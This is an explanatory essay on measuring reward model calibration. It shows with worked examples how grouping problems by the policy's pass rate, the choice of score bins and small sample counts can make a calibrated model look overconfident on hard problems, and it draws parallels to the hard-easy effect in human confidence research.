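# How difficulty grouping and bin choice change reward model calibration results

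## What calibration of a reward model means and how problem difficulty is measured

A reward model scores the output of another model, called the policy. In mathematics and programming, the policy is a language model that writes solutions, and a program can check most of them by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Developers use the scores to pick the best of many solutions, to decide how many more to sample, and to train the policy. Developers can also interpret a score between 0 and 1 as the probability that a solution will pass the check, so 0.8 means an 80% chance. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match the rates at which solutions pass.

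Calibration matters for deciding how many solutions to sample, but not for picking the best one, which depends only on the order of the scores. Most published results show poor calibration. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often overestimate the chance of success, most of all on hard problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026), which shares an author with the first paper, starts from the same finding. But whether a reward model appears overconfident or underconfident also depends on how the analyst groups problems by difficulty, where the analyst sets the boundaries between score bins, and how many hard problems the dataset contains.

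### Three things a score can predict

The answer to the problem "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" is 24. Suppose a policy samples eight solutions independently, and a checker passes the two whose final answer is 24. A reward model that has not seen the answer scores the eight solutions 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Both correct solutions are among the three that scored 0.9.

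Such a score can predict, for example, whether a finished solution is correct. The outcome, Z, is then already fixed at 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), but the reward model has no access to it. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that Z = 1 for that solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on 100 sampled solutions per problem, with labels from an automatic check of the final answer. They point out that these labels contain errors, because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, asked a language model whether the final answer was correct, then adjusted its probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions.

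A process reward model (PRM) scores partial solutions. Even a perfect judge could usually give only a probability between 0 and 1 that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, because the policy may continue well or badly. Park and colleagues interpret the PRM's score as this probability, and they estimate the true value by letting the policy finish the same partial solution many times and counting the successes.

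Whether it is fair to interpret a PRM's score as the policy's chance of success depends on how the PRM was trained. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained theirs on the results of repeated continuations from partial solutions, so its scores do estimate that chance. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human labels of single steps and multiplied the step probabilities to get the probability that every step in a solution is correct. This probability can differ from the policy's chance of success. For example, a weak policy may fail to finish a proof even if the first three lines are flawless. Park and colleagues give a related reason for miscalibration. The chance of success depends on which model continues the solution and how it samples, and a PRM receives neither as input.

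A score can also predict the policy's pass rate, the probability that it solves a given problem in one sampled attempt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, define it for a problem x as

p(x) = Pr[the answer is correct | the policy samples a solution to x]

and estimate it by the share of correct answers among 64 samples. For the divisor problem the estimate is 2/8 = 0.25. The pass rate is the success probability of a partial solution that has not yet begun, so a predictor of it needs nothing but the problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built such predictors by fitting linear models to a policy's internal activations before it had written anything, with success rates over 5 or 50 samples as the targets. A problem-level score of this sort is identical for all eight solutions and cannot help anyone choose between them.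 The scores in the example are response-level: they vary from one solution to the next.

### Calibration, the signed gap and the error measures

A reward model is calibrated if, among the items to which it gives score r, a fraction r turn out correct:

E[Z | r] = r for every score r that occurs.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates calibration with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. For a reward model, the expected fraction correct is an average over both problems and sampled solutions. Calibration therefore depends on the mix of problems and the policy that generates the solutions, and a calibrated reward model can become miscalibrated when either changes.

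An exact score rarely repeats often enough to test the equation at that value. Analysts therefore group items whose scores fall in the same interval, called a score bin, and compare the bin's mean score with its observed success rate. For any group of items, the signed gap is the mean score minus the observed success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence.

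Not every paper uses that sign convention. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) lists a "calibration bias" of −0.4022 for a model with an accuracy of 0.2066. The minus sign in that table must mark overconfidence, because if it meant underconfidence, the model's mean confidence would be below zero.

The table below shows the eight solutions to the divisor problem (A) and two solutions to an easier problem (B), grouped into two bins, one for scores below 0.5 and one for scores of 0.5 or above.

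| Item | Problem | Score r | Outcome Z | Score bin | (r − Z)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 1 | high | 0.01 |
| 2 | A | 0.9 | 1 | high | 0.01 |
| 3 | A | 0.9 | 0 | high | 0.81 |
| 4 | A | 0.7 | 0 | high | 0.49 |
| 5 | A | 0.6 | 0 | high | 0.36 |
| 6 | A | 0.2 | 0 | low | 0.04 |
| 7 | A | 0.1 | 0 | low | 0.01 |
| 8 | A | 0.1 | 0 | low | 0.01 |
| 9 | B | 0.8 | 1 | high | 0.04 |
| 10 | B | 0.4 | 1 | low | 0.36 |

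Over all ten items the mean score is 0.56 and the base rate, the share of correct solutions, is 0.40. The overall signed gap is +0.16. The high bin has six items with a mean score of 0.80 and three successes, a gap of +0.30. The low bin has four items with a mean score of 0.20 and one success, a gap of −0.05. (With so few items these gaps would prove nothing about a real reward model. Chance alone moves a success rate over six items by 0.15 or 0.2.)

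Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute gap in each score bin and averages it, weighting each bin by its share of the items. With n_b items in bin b and N in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean score in b − success rate in b|.

Guo and colleagues use intervals of equal width and credit the measure to Naeini and co-authors (2015). Here ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. It exceeds the overall gap of 0.16 because ECE adds the absolute gaps, while the overall gap is a signed sum in which the low bin's small underconfidence cancels part of the overconfidence. When every bin errs in the same direction, ECE equals the size of the overall gap, as it does for the model with the bias of −0.4022, whose ECE is 0.4022.

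Average calibration error weights every bin equally, regardless of how many items it holds. For the table, it is (0.30 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.175.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score and its outcome, here 2.14 / 10 = 0.214, and lower is better.

### A calibrated score can be useless

Suppose a rule gives all ten solutions the score 0.4, the base rate, regardless of their content. Every solution lands in the same score bin, where the mean score and the success rate are both 0.4, so ECE and average calibration error are both 0. The rule also satisfies the definition of calibration without any binning, since 0.4 is the only score it gives and 40% of the solutions with that score are correct.

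The constant rule therefore has an ECE of 0 and the reward model 0.20, where lower is better, even though only the reward model's predictions carry information about which solutions are right. Park and colleagues warn that binned measures can favour a predictor that collapses to the average in this way. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE, but on their fixed benchmarks they rely on the Brier score and log-loss for comparisons instead. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the actual outcome.

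The Brier score of the constant rule is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, slightly worse than the reward model's 0.214. Writing c(r) for the true success rate among items with score r, one can split the Brier score into two parts:

Brier = E[(r − c(r))²] + E[c(r)(1 − c(r))].

The left-hand term measures miscalibration. The right-hand term measures how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the score is known, and it shrinks only if the scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones. For the constant rule, the left-hand term is zero and the right-hand term is the full 0.24, because a constant score doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

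For partial solutions, some of that uncertainty is irreducible if the analyst compares each score with the 0-or-1 outcome of a single continuation. Park and colleagues instead compared scores with success rates over many continuations, which lets the Brier score approach zero. Brier scores from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable. One of their recalibrated PRMs reached a Brier score of 0.0029 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, with solutions from a small policy (Llama-3.2-1B). That policy solved only about 0.4% of its attempts, so a prediction near zero was nearly always good.

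Calibrated but barely informative scores also occur in practice. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) covers uncertainty scores for code rather than reward models, but the same calculations apply. Recalibration substantially lowered the Brier score on the programming benchmarks MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The Brier skill score, normally the proportional improvement over always predicting the base rate, stayed close to zero, reaching only about 0.01 to 0.02 for most models. In the ten-item example, the skill score is 1 − 0.214 / 0.24, or about 0.11.

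### Score bins and difficulty groups

The word "bin" has two meanings in this literature. Guo and colleagues bin predictions by confidence, and Park and colleagues also refer to confidence bins. Snell and colleagues and *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training policies, use "difficulty bins" to mean sets of problems. From here on, "score bin" means a group of items with similar scores, and "difficulty group" means a group of problems of similar difficulty.

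The gaps for the ten items change depending on whether they are grouped by score or by problem. Grouped by score, the gap is +0.30 in the high bin and −0.05 in the low bin. Grouped by problem, the eight solutions to A have a mean score of 0.55 and a success rate of 0.25, a gap of +0.30, while the two solutions to B have a mean score of 0.60 and a success rate of 1, a gap of −0.40. The reward model looks badly underconfident on B, the easy problem, although the only negative gap by score is −0.05.

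Calibration constrains the gaps between mean reward and true accuracy within score bins, not within groups of problems. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model can therefore show sizeable gaps when problems are grouped by the policy's pass rate. Agnihotri and Kapoor report a mean reward of 0.28 and a true accuracy of 0.17 on 1,758 training problems that their policy mostly failed before training. They conclude from this signed gap of +0.11 that the reward becomes overconfident on such problems. They may well be right, but the gap does not establish this unless we also examine how the group was formed.

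### How the pass rate came to define difficulty

MATH, a widely used benchmark of competition problems, has hand-assigned difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Lightman and colleagues used a model's pass rate instead of these levels when they tested whether their PRM outperformed their outcome reward model only on hard problems. They ranked 500 randomly chosen MATH test problems by how often a policy fine-tuned from GPT-4 solved them, then split the ranking into quintiles of about 100 problems each. The PRM did better in all five. In the easiest quintile, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the number of solutions to choose from grew, which they attributed to wrong solutions that it scored highly.

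They do not state how many samples they used to calculate the pass rates, but they probably used all 1,860 solutions they generated per problem for the study. The pass rates they quote for individual problems run from 0.1% to 93.5%, and 0.1% would correspond to one or two correct solutions in 1,860.

A year later Snell and colleagues adopted the approach, citing Lightman and colleagues, and applied it to the same 500 problems with a different policy, a version of Google's PaLM 2. They drew 2,048 samples per problem and again made five groups. They wanted a difficulty measure that would tell them which method makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation on a given problem. The policy's pass rate predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's hand labels did. On easy problems, beam search (a method that uses the PRM to steer a solution step by step) got worse with more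 computation, while on moderately hard ones it beat sampling many solutions and picking the best. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the standard approach's performance with as little as a quarter of the computation.

Both papers used the groups to compare methods on the same problems. If the selection process made a group slightly unusual, every method was still tested on that same group. A calibration study that borrows the groups, however, compares a score with the same success rate that was used to form them.

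The definition still has advantages, because difficulty differs between models. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano had failed at least once. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-5-nano, 32.3% of the problems moved between the categories never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Part of that movement must be noise, since gpt-oss-120b had eight attempts per problem, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight out of eight in 43% of cases. I would still be surprised if noise explained all of it. The same paper finds that problems become much harder for an unchanged policy when the length limit on its answers is shorter, so a pass rate depends on the problem, the policy and the length limit.

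How hard a problem is for people is a poor substitute for how hard it is for a model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared difficulty ratings for competition problems, derived from the results of students who sat them, with the difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B that they predicted from the model's activations. The rank correlation fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45 as they let the model reason for longer.

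Measuring the pass rate also takes only a checker and more samples, with no annotator, and the rate can be remeasured as the policy changes during training. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) defines difficulty as one minus the success rate under the current policy, and distinguishes the true rate from the rate estimated from a few responses. This distinction also matters in calibration work, because few studies sample as heavily as the early ones did. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) groups the 500 MATH problems by a base model's results over 32 responses, and one group contains 63 problems with no correct response. *DRIFT* uses 8 or 16 samples and averages over past rounds of training because the estimates fluctuate so much. For a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.011 with 2,048 samples and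 0.18 with 8.

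## Why grouping by pass rate can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated

Suppose an analyst knows every problem's pass rate p exactly, groups the problems by p, and finds a positive signed gap for the hard problems and a negative one for the easy ones. A calibrated reward model can produce these gaps. If its scores depend only on the problem, it must produce them unless every score equals that problem's pass rate.

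### Scores that depend only on the problem

If a problem-level score r is calibrated, the policy succeeds in a fraction r of its attempts at problems with that score. Each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, so this fraction is also the average pass rate of those problems:

E[p | r] = r.

The scores and the pass rates therefore have the same mean, the base rate, written μ below. Averaging first within each score gives their covariance:

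E[rp] = E[r × E[p | r]] = E[r²]

Cov(r, p) = E[r²] − μ² = Var(r).

Grouping by pass rate shows how the mean score changes with p. The least-squares line that predicts r from p has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of p:

slope = Var(r) / Var(p).

This slope cannot exceed 1. Problems with the same score usually differ in pass rate, and the variance of p is the variance of the scores plus the average variance that remains among problems with the same score:

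Var(p) = Var(r) + E[Var(p | r)].

The slope is 1 only when nothing remains, which means that the score equals the pass rate on every problem. For any less informative score, the mean score rises by less than 0.1 when the pass rate rises by 0.1. The line passes through the point where both r and p equal μ, so the signed gap along it is

gap at p = (1 − slope) × (μ − p).

The gap is positive below the base rate and negative above it. Predicting r from p gives a slope of less than 1, even though predicting p from r in the same data gives a slope of Cov(r, p) / Var(r) = 1, as calibration requires.

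A group in the middle of the range can depart from the straight-line trend, but the hardest and easiest groups can err in only one direction. If a problem-level score is calibrated, problems that share a score have an average pass rate equal to it. When we keep only the problems with pass rates at or below some cut-off, the average pass rate at each score can only fall or stay the same. The average score of the remaining problems is therefore at least as high as their average pass rate. So the hardest fifth of a dataset can never look underconfident, and by the same argument the easiest fifth can never look overconfident.

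The pattern is largest for the least informative score. A constant score equal to the base rate has a slope of 0, so its gap is μ − p. In the ten-item table above, a constant score of 0.4 is calibrated but would look overconfident by 0.15 on problem A and underconfident by 0.60 on problem B. When a problem-level score is calibrated, larger gaps mean that it reveals less about difficulty.

### A worked example with four types of problem

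Suppose a dataset holds four types of problem in equal numbers.

| Problem type | Score r | Pass rate p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Problems that score 0.3 have an average pass rate of (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.3, and problems that score 0.7 have an average of 0.7, so the score is calibrated. When we group by pass rate, though, problems with p = 0.1 have a gap of +0.2 and those with p = 0.9 have a gap of −0.2. The two types with p = 0.5 together have a mean score of 0.5 and no gap. The variance of the scores is 0.04 and that of the pass rates is 0.08, so the slope is 0.5, and the formula (1 − 0.5) × (0.5 − p) gives these gaps.

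A developer who thinks the gaps are a fault might try to remove them by lowering the low scores and raising the high ones. The next table shows the effect of two such changes.

| Scores for types 1–2 / 3–4 | Gap, low score | Gap, high score | Gap, p = 0.1 | Gap, p = 0.5 | Gap, p = 0.9 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.7 (original) | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
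| 0.1 / 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the gap in every pass-rate group disappears. But the policy solves 30% of its attempts at problems scored 0.1 and only 70% at problems scored 0.9. The Brier score rises to 0.25, the same as scoring every problem 0.5, so the change has cancelled out all the benefit of the information in the score.

The original scores are also the ones a user would want. Someone deciding how much computation to spend on a problem knows its score but not its pass rate, so it matters to them that problems with a score of 0.3 have a 30% success rate on average. The hardest of these problems have a success rate of only 10%, but the user can't tell from the score which ones they are.

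The signed gaps, weighted by each group's share of the items, add up to the overall gap however the items are grouped. For a calibrated model the overall gap is zero, so positive gaps on hard problems must be offset by negative gaps elsewhere. If a reward model is overconfident in every difficulty group, grouping by pass rate cannot fully explain the overconfidence. In the ten-item table, the weighted gaps by problem add up to the overall gap of +0.16, which would be a real calibration error in a dataset large enough to rule out chance.

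### Scores for individual solutions

Most reward models score individual solutions, and the algebra constrains them less. Suppose half of the solutions in a dataset are correct, and a verifier gives 0.8 to 80% of the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, and 0.2 to the rest. Of every 100 solutions, 40 correct and 10 wrong ones get 0.8, a success rate of 0.8. The other 10 correct and 40 wrong ones get 0.2, a success rate of 0.2. The verifier is calibrated because each score matches the success rate of the solutions that get it.

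Correct solutions have a mean score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and wrong ones have a mean score of 0.32. If the verifier separates right from wrong equally well on every problem, the mean score on a problem with pass rate p is

0.68p + 0.32(1 − p) = 0.32 + 0.36p,

and subtracting p gives the gap:

gap at p = 0.32 − 0.64p.

The table applies these formulas to three pass rates and adds the success rate of the solutions that score 0.8.

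| Pass rate p | Mean score | Signed gap | Success rate of solutions scoring 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.356 | +0.256 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.644 | −0.256 | 0.97 |

On a problem with a pass rate of 0.1, a score of 0.8 thus means a 31% chance of being correct. This is a limitation, and an analyst who knew the pass rate could correct for it with Bayes' rule. But the verifier does not receive the pass rate. It could at best estimate it from the text of the problem, and it can avoid the gap only to the extent that it can make this estimate. The gap is zero at a pass rate of 0.5 because the verifier's scores fit a base rate of 0.5, and they would be less well calibrated on a dataset with a different base rate.

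Agnihotri and Kapoor found a gap of +0.11 on problems their policy mostly failed, where accuracy was 0.17. At that pass rate, the same gap line for the calibrated verifier gives 0.32 − 0.64 × 0.17, or about +0.21. A calibrated reward could therefore have shown a gap as large as theirs on problems chosen for their low success rate.

For response-level scores, however, a calibrated model need not show the pattern. Suppose a dataset has two equally common problems, C with a pass rate of 0.4 and D with a pass rate of 0.6, and the policy writes 100 solutions to each. A reward model gives one score to all 100 solutions to D and 10 of the 40 correct solutions to C, and another score to the remaining 90 solutions to C. In the first group, 70 of the 110 solutions are correct, so a calibrated model must score them 0.636. In the second, 30 of the 90 are correct, so it must score them 0.333.

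The mean score on C is 0.1 × 0.636 + 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.364, which is 0.036 below its pass rate. The mean score on D is 0.636, which is 0.036 above its pass rate. Although the reward model is perfectly calibrated, it looks underconfident on the harder problem and overconfident on the easier one, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. The 10 solutions to C with the higher score are all correct, so the right score for them alone would be 1. Because they share a score with the solutions to D, their score is below 1 and the score of D's solutions is above 0.6.

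The earlier proof fails here because calibration now fixes the covariance of the score with the outcome Z of each solution, Cov(r, Z) = Var(r). Part of that covariance comes from telling right from wrong solutions to the same problem, which leaves

Cov(r, p) = Var(r) − E[Cov(r, Z | problem)].

In the example, Var(r) is 0.0227 and the average covariance within problems is 0.0091, so Cov(r, p) is 0.0136. The variance of the pass rates is only 0.01, so the slope of the mean score on p is 1.36. Unlike a calibrated problem-level score, a response-level score can vary more than the pass rates do.

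This example is contrived. It needs a reward model that can identify some correct solutions to the harder problem with certainty but cannot distinguish between any two solutions to the easier one, and even then the gaps are small. The limits of the scale also favour the usual pattern. In a group with pass rate p, the signed gap must lie between −p and 1 − p, so at a pass rate of 0.05 a reward model can be underconfident by at most 0.05 but overconfident by up to 0.95. We should therefore expect the usual pattern on datasets with many problems that the policy almost never or almost always solves. Still, neither the usual pattern nor its reverse is enough to show that a reward model is miscalibrated.

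### Selecting cases by their outcome

The most extreme way to group by difficulty is to group solutions by whether they turned out correct. For the 80/20 verifier, the correct solutions have a mean score of 0.68 and a success rate of 1, a gap of −0.32. This gap doesn't show that the verifier is underconfident, because any score below 1 would give a negative gap on correct solutions. The wrong solutions have a gap of +0.32. These gaps are the values of the line 0.32 − 0.64p at p = 1 for correct solutions and p = 0 for wrong ones. A pass rate is an average of outcomes, so grouping by pass rate also selects solutions by outcome, but less strongly.

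The problem is well known in the evaluation of weather and economic forecasts. A calibrated forecaster gives a 30% probability of a storm on many days, and a storm follows on three in ten of them. If critics check only the days when a storm hit, these forecasts look like failures, because every forecast below 100% is too low on those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, since a forecaster who is checked only after disasters does best by predicting a disaster every day.

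A developer who evaluates a reward model only on hard problems has an incentive to choose one whose scores are too low over the whole dataset. In the four-type example, a rule that scores every problem 0.1 has no gap on the problems with p = 0.1, while the calibrated score has a gap of +0.2. The Brier score also favors the constant rule on these problems, at 0.09 against 0.13 for the calibrated score. Over the whole dataset, however, the constant rule is underconfident by 0.4, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.41 against 0.21.

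*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) shows how to construct this kind of unfair test. It starts with a set of claims on which a perfectly rational person is calibrated, so that 80% of the claims held with 80% confidence are true, and then secretly removes all the true claims. The person is still 80% confident in some of the remaining claims, but none of them are true, even though the person's reasoning hasn't changed. Sorting problems by pass rate removes successes less completely, but the low group still contains more failures than you would expect from its scores.

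Another of Dorst's examples applies to problem-level scores even without any selection. An urn holds 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins, and someone draws a coin and tosses it 100 times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for each toss, yet the coin will land heads either every time or never. Repeated attempts at one problem are similarly related, because they all share its pass rate. Sampling a thousand more solutions to that problem measures its pass rate more precisely but barely tests the calibration of a problem-level score, because that test requires many problems.

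Grouping examples by score alone, as score bins do, does not make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Similarly, a calibrated forecaster has no gap between the forecast and the observed rate on days with a 30% forecast, because the forecaster chose that number before anyone knew the outcome.

### The hard-easy effect in research on human confidence

Psychologists argued over the same pattern long before reward models existed. In their standard experiment, people answer general-knowledge questions with two options, such as which of two countries has the larger population, and state their confidence in each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. This became known as the hard-easy effect. *Naive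 Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) recounts that by the 1990s some reviewers regarded it as one of the two main findings about human confidence, along with overconfidence in general.

Many psychologists attributed overconfidence to flaws in thinking, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports one's answer. Juslin and colleagues object that such accounts explain only half of the effect. A one-sided search could make people overconfident on hard questions, but it is unclear why the search would start to favour the opposite answer once people get more than 75% of questions right.

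Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) gave a different account in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, which set out to reconcile two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Studies of how people revise their opinions had sorted judgements by objective probability and found them too cautious, while calibration studies sorted them by stated confidence and mostly found overconfidence. A model in which people have accurate inner judgements but report them with random error can reproduce both results. In the four-type example, the scores 0.2 and 0.8 are likewise too extreme when grouped by score and not extreme enough when grouped by pass rate.

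#### The case that the effect is an artefact

Juslin and colleagues pursued the statistical explanation furthest, collecting results from 130 independent samples of participants. In 35 of these, the researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all countries of the world. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions in some other way or had not explained how. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups, but accuracy was 0.72 on the random sets and 0.64 on the others, so people were overconfident by 0.01 on the random sets and by 0.09 on the rest. Juslin and colleagues suggest that people who write quizzes favour surprising facts, on which otherwise sound reasoning leads to the wrong answer.

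Even on the random sets, overconfidence fell as accuracy rose, with a slope of −0.53. Juslin and colleagues name three statistical causes that could produce such a slope without any flaw in people's judgement:

- The confidence scale has ends. Random error in using it can only lower a confidence of 100% and only raise one of 50%.
- Observed accuracy enters the comparison twice, once as the measure of difficulty and once in the gap, so chance errors in it create a slope.
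- Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so confidence varies less than it would if it followed accuracy exactly.

They corrected for the scale ends and for the double use of accuracy in 17 random sets from their own laboratory. The slope shrank from −0.63 to −0.20 and was no longer statistically significant. This is limited evidence for an artefact, because the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.07 and so includes clearly negative slopes as well as zero. They also warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined.

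Their most telling result, which needs no correction, is that neither the random nor the other sets showed a slope reliably different from zero when they plotted overconfidence against mean confidence instead of accuracy. They attribute this mainly to accuracy having more measurement error than confidence. The slope result derived above predicts the same difference between the two plots even if accuracy has no measurement error, because a calibrated judge's overconfidence shows no trend by confidence but a clear trend by accuracy.

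The published figures allow a rough check. On the random sets, the standard deviation was 0.04 for mean confidence and 0.07 for accuracy. If people were calibrated across sets, the slope of confidence on accuracy would be (0.04 / 0.07)², or 0.33, and the slope of the gap would be 0.33 − 1 = −0.67. The observed gap slope was −0.53. On the non-random sets, the standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.08, which give a predicted gap slope of −0.75, and the observed slope was −0.72. These predictions could be off by more than 0.1 because the published standard deviations have only two decimals. Still, the hard-easy effect in these data is about as large as one would expect from calibrated people. The slope does not measure or explain the average overconfidence of 0.09 on the non-random sets.

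Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived a general condition for the effect. Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever

(standard deviation of confidence) × (correlation of confidence and accuracy) < (standard deviation of accuracy).

Dividing both sides by the standard deviation of accuracy turns this into the condition that the slope of confidence on accuracy is below 1. The condition holds for a student who states confidence at random, since the correlation is then zero. In Merkle's model it also holds for a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question, because observed accuracy varies by chance on short tests. He concludes that the effect is useless for telling good judges from bad ones. He adds that comparing two tests can show a reversal even when the overall trend is clearly negative, so a study with only one hard and one easy benchmark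 is weak evidence for or against the effect.

#### The case that part of the effect is real

Whether the effect is real depends on what it is supposed to show. A stable tendency for confidence to vary less than accuracy would be a fact about people, even if it involved no irrationality. Juslin and colleagues accept this for their third cause, an imperfect correlation between confidence and accuracy in the whole population of questions. Given that correlation, the same hard sets will look overconfident each time someone repeats the study, and Juslin and colleagues call this a more genuine effect than the others. The slope result for reward models is the same kind of effect, because it holds when pass rates are known exactly.

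Some overconfidence also remains when questions are sampled better. On hard sets that Juslin and colleagues matched at 65% correct, people were overconfident by 0.10 when the questions were not randomly sampled and by 0.05 when they were. In a review, Harvey (1997) noted that some overconfidence appeared to remain after researchers had dealt with the choice of questions. He objected that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to use the word "overconfidence" for something quite different from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some force, because showing that random error could produce a pattern does not show that it did. An error in reported confidence can also be a defect in itself when other people rely on the judge's numbers.

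When an experiment sets difficulty through the task, it doesn't need to sort people's answers by their own results. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) had 410 participants solve anagrams at up to three levels, with money at stake. Participants estimated their chances of success at each level beforehand and again after four rounds. They were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones, and their overconfidence grew faster than their knowledge of their own ability. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues attribute this to doubt, which pulls people away from their initial beliefs. The first forecasts would probably show some of this pattern even without such doubt, because participants had seen only a one-minute demonstration and had little reason to give very different numbers for each level. Inexperience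 is a weaker explanation for the errors that persisted with practice.

A general tendency to flatter oneself doesn't fit the evidence well either. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, both errors reverse. It would be odd for self-flattery to raise people's estimates of their own scores while lowering their estimates of their rank.

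The clearest evidence that the size of the effect can reveal a real weakness comes from language models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. Each model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability that any guess falls within each range, so the accuracy figures contain no sampling noise. A question's difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would succeed, so it does not depend on how any model performed.

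For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it adjusts fully to difficulty. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five models built to reason at length before answering, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally accurate. On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34% and their chance of success was about 10%.

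Michael and colleagues regard regression to the mean, the imperfect link between confidence and accuracy, as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect. In this test, though, the link did not have to be weak, because each question included the margin, the person's sex and the age already reached, and several models used that information well. A model whose confidence barely changes between a margin of 1 year and one of 20 years is failing to use available information. This also qualifies Merkle's conclusion. We can learn almost nothing about a judge from the mere presence of a hard-easy effect, but differences in its size between judges who answer the same questions can be informative.

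## What happens when the scored samples also define difficulty

Analysts estimate a problem's true pass rate from a few samples, often eight, and then usually use the same outcomes to calculate the success rate in the signed gap. Luck in those samples can therefore move a problem into a harder or easier group and shift that group's success rate in the same direction. This creates gaps even for a score that equals the true pass rate on every problem, which would show no gap in any group if the analyst knew the pass rates exactly. Juslin and colleagues corrected for the same double use of accuracy in their data on human confidence.

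### Problems where every sample failed or every sample passed

When all eight solutions to a problem fail or all eight pass, the grouping rule determines the sign of any calibration gap, regardless of the reward model. On problems where all eight failed, every outcome is 0, so the signed gap equals the mean score and any score above 0 counts as overconfidence. On problems where all eight passed, every outcome is 1, so any score below 1 counts as underconfidence.

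The policy can solve some of the problems that it failed eight times out of eight. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 produces eight failures in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. A score of 0.1 is then exactly right but looks 0.1 too high. The other 57% of the time, the observed rate is at least 0.125, so the same score looks too low. These errors cancel on average over all possible draws of eight, but they no longer cancel when problems are sorted by the number of correct solutions, because sorting puts the unlucky draws in one group.

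Luck can matter even with many more samples. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged model, Qwen3-8B, twice on 60 AIME problems, with 128 attempts per problem each time. It never solved 25 of the problems in one run, but solved 7 of those 25 once each in the other. When they pooled eleven such runs, for 1,408 attempts per problem, only 10 problems remained unsolved. They note that if all 128 attempts fail, we can conclude only that the pass rate is below 0.023, with 95% confidence. For eight attempts, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.31.

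Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found that the sign of a measured change can also be fixed in a different kind of evaluation. They reanalysed SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without packages of written instructions called skills. Each agent-task pair had at most three runs per condition. In 823 of the 1,421 pairs, every run without the skill failed, so the pass rate could not fall when the skill was added, and it rose in 365. In another 259 pairs, every run without the skill passed, so the pass rate could not rise, and it fell in 66.

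### The size of the effect in every group

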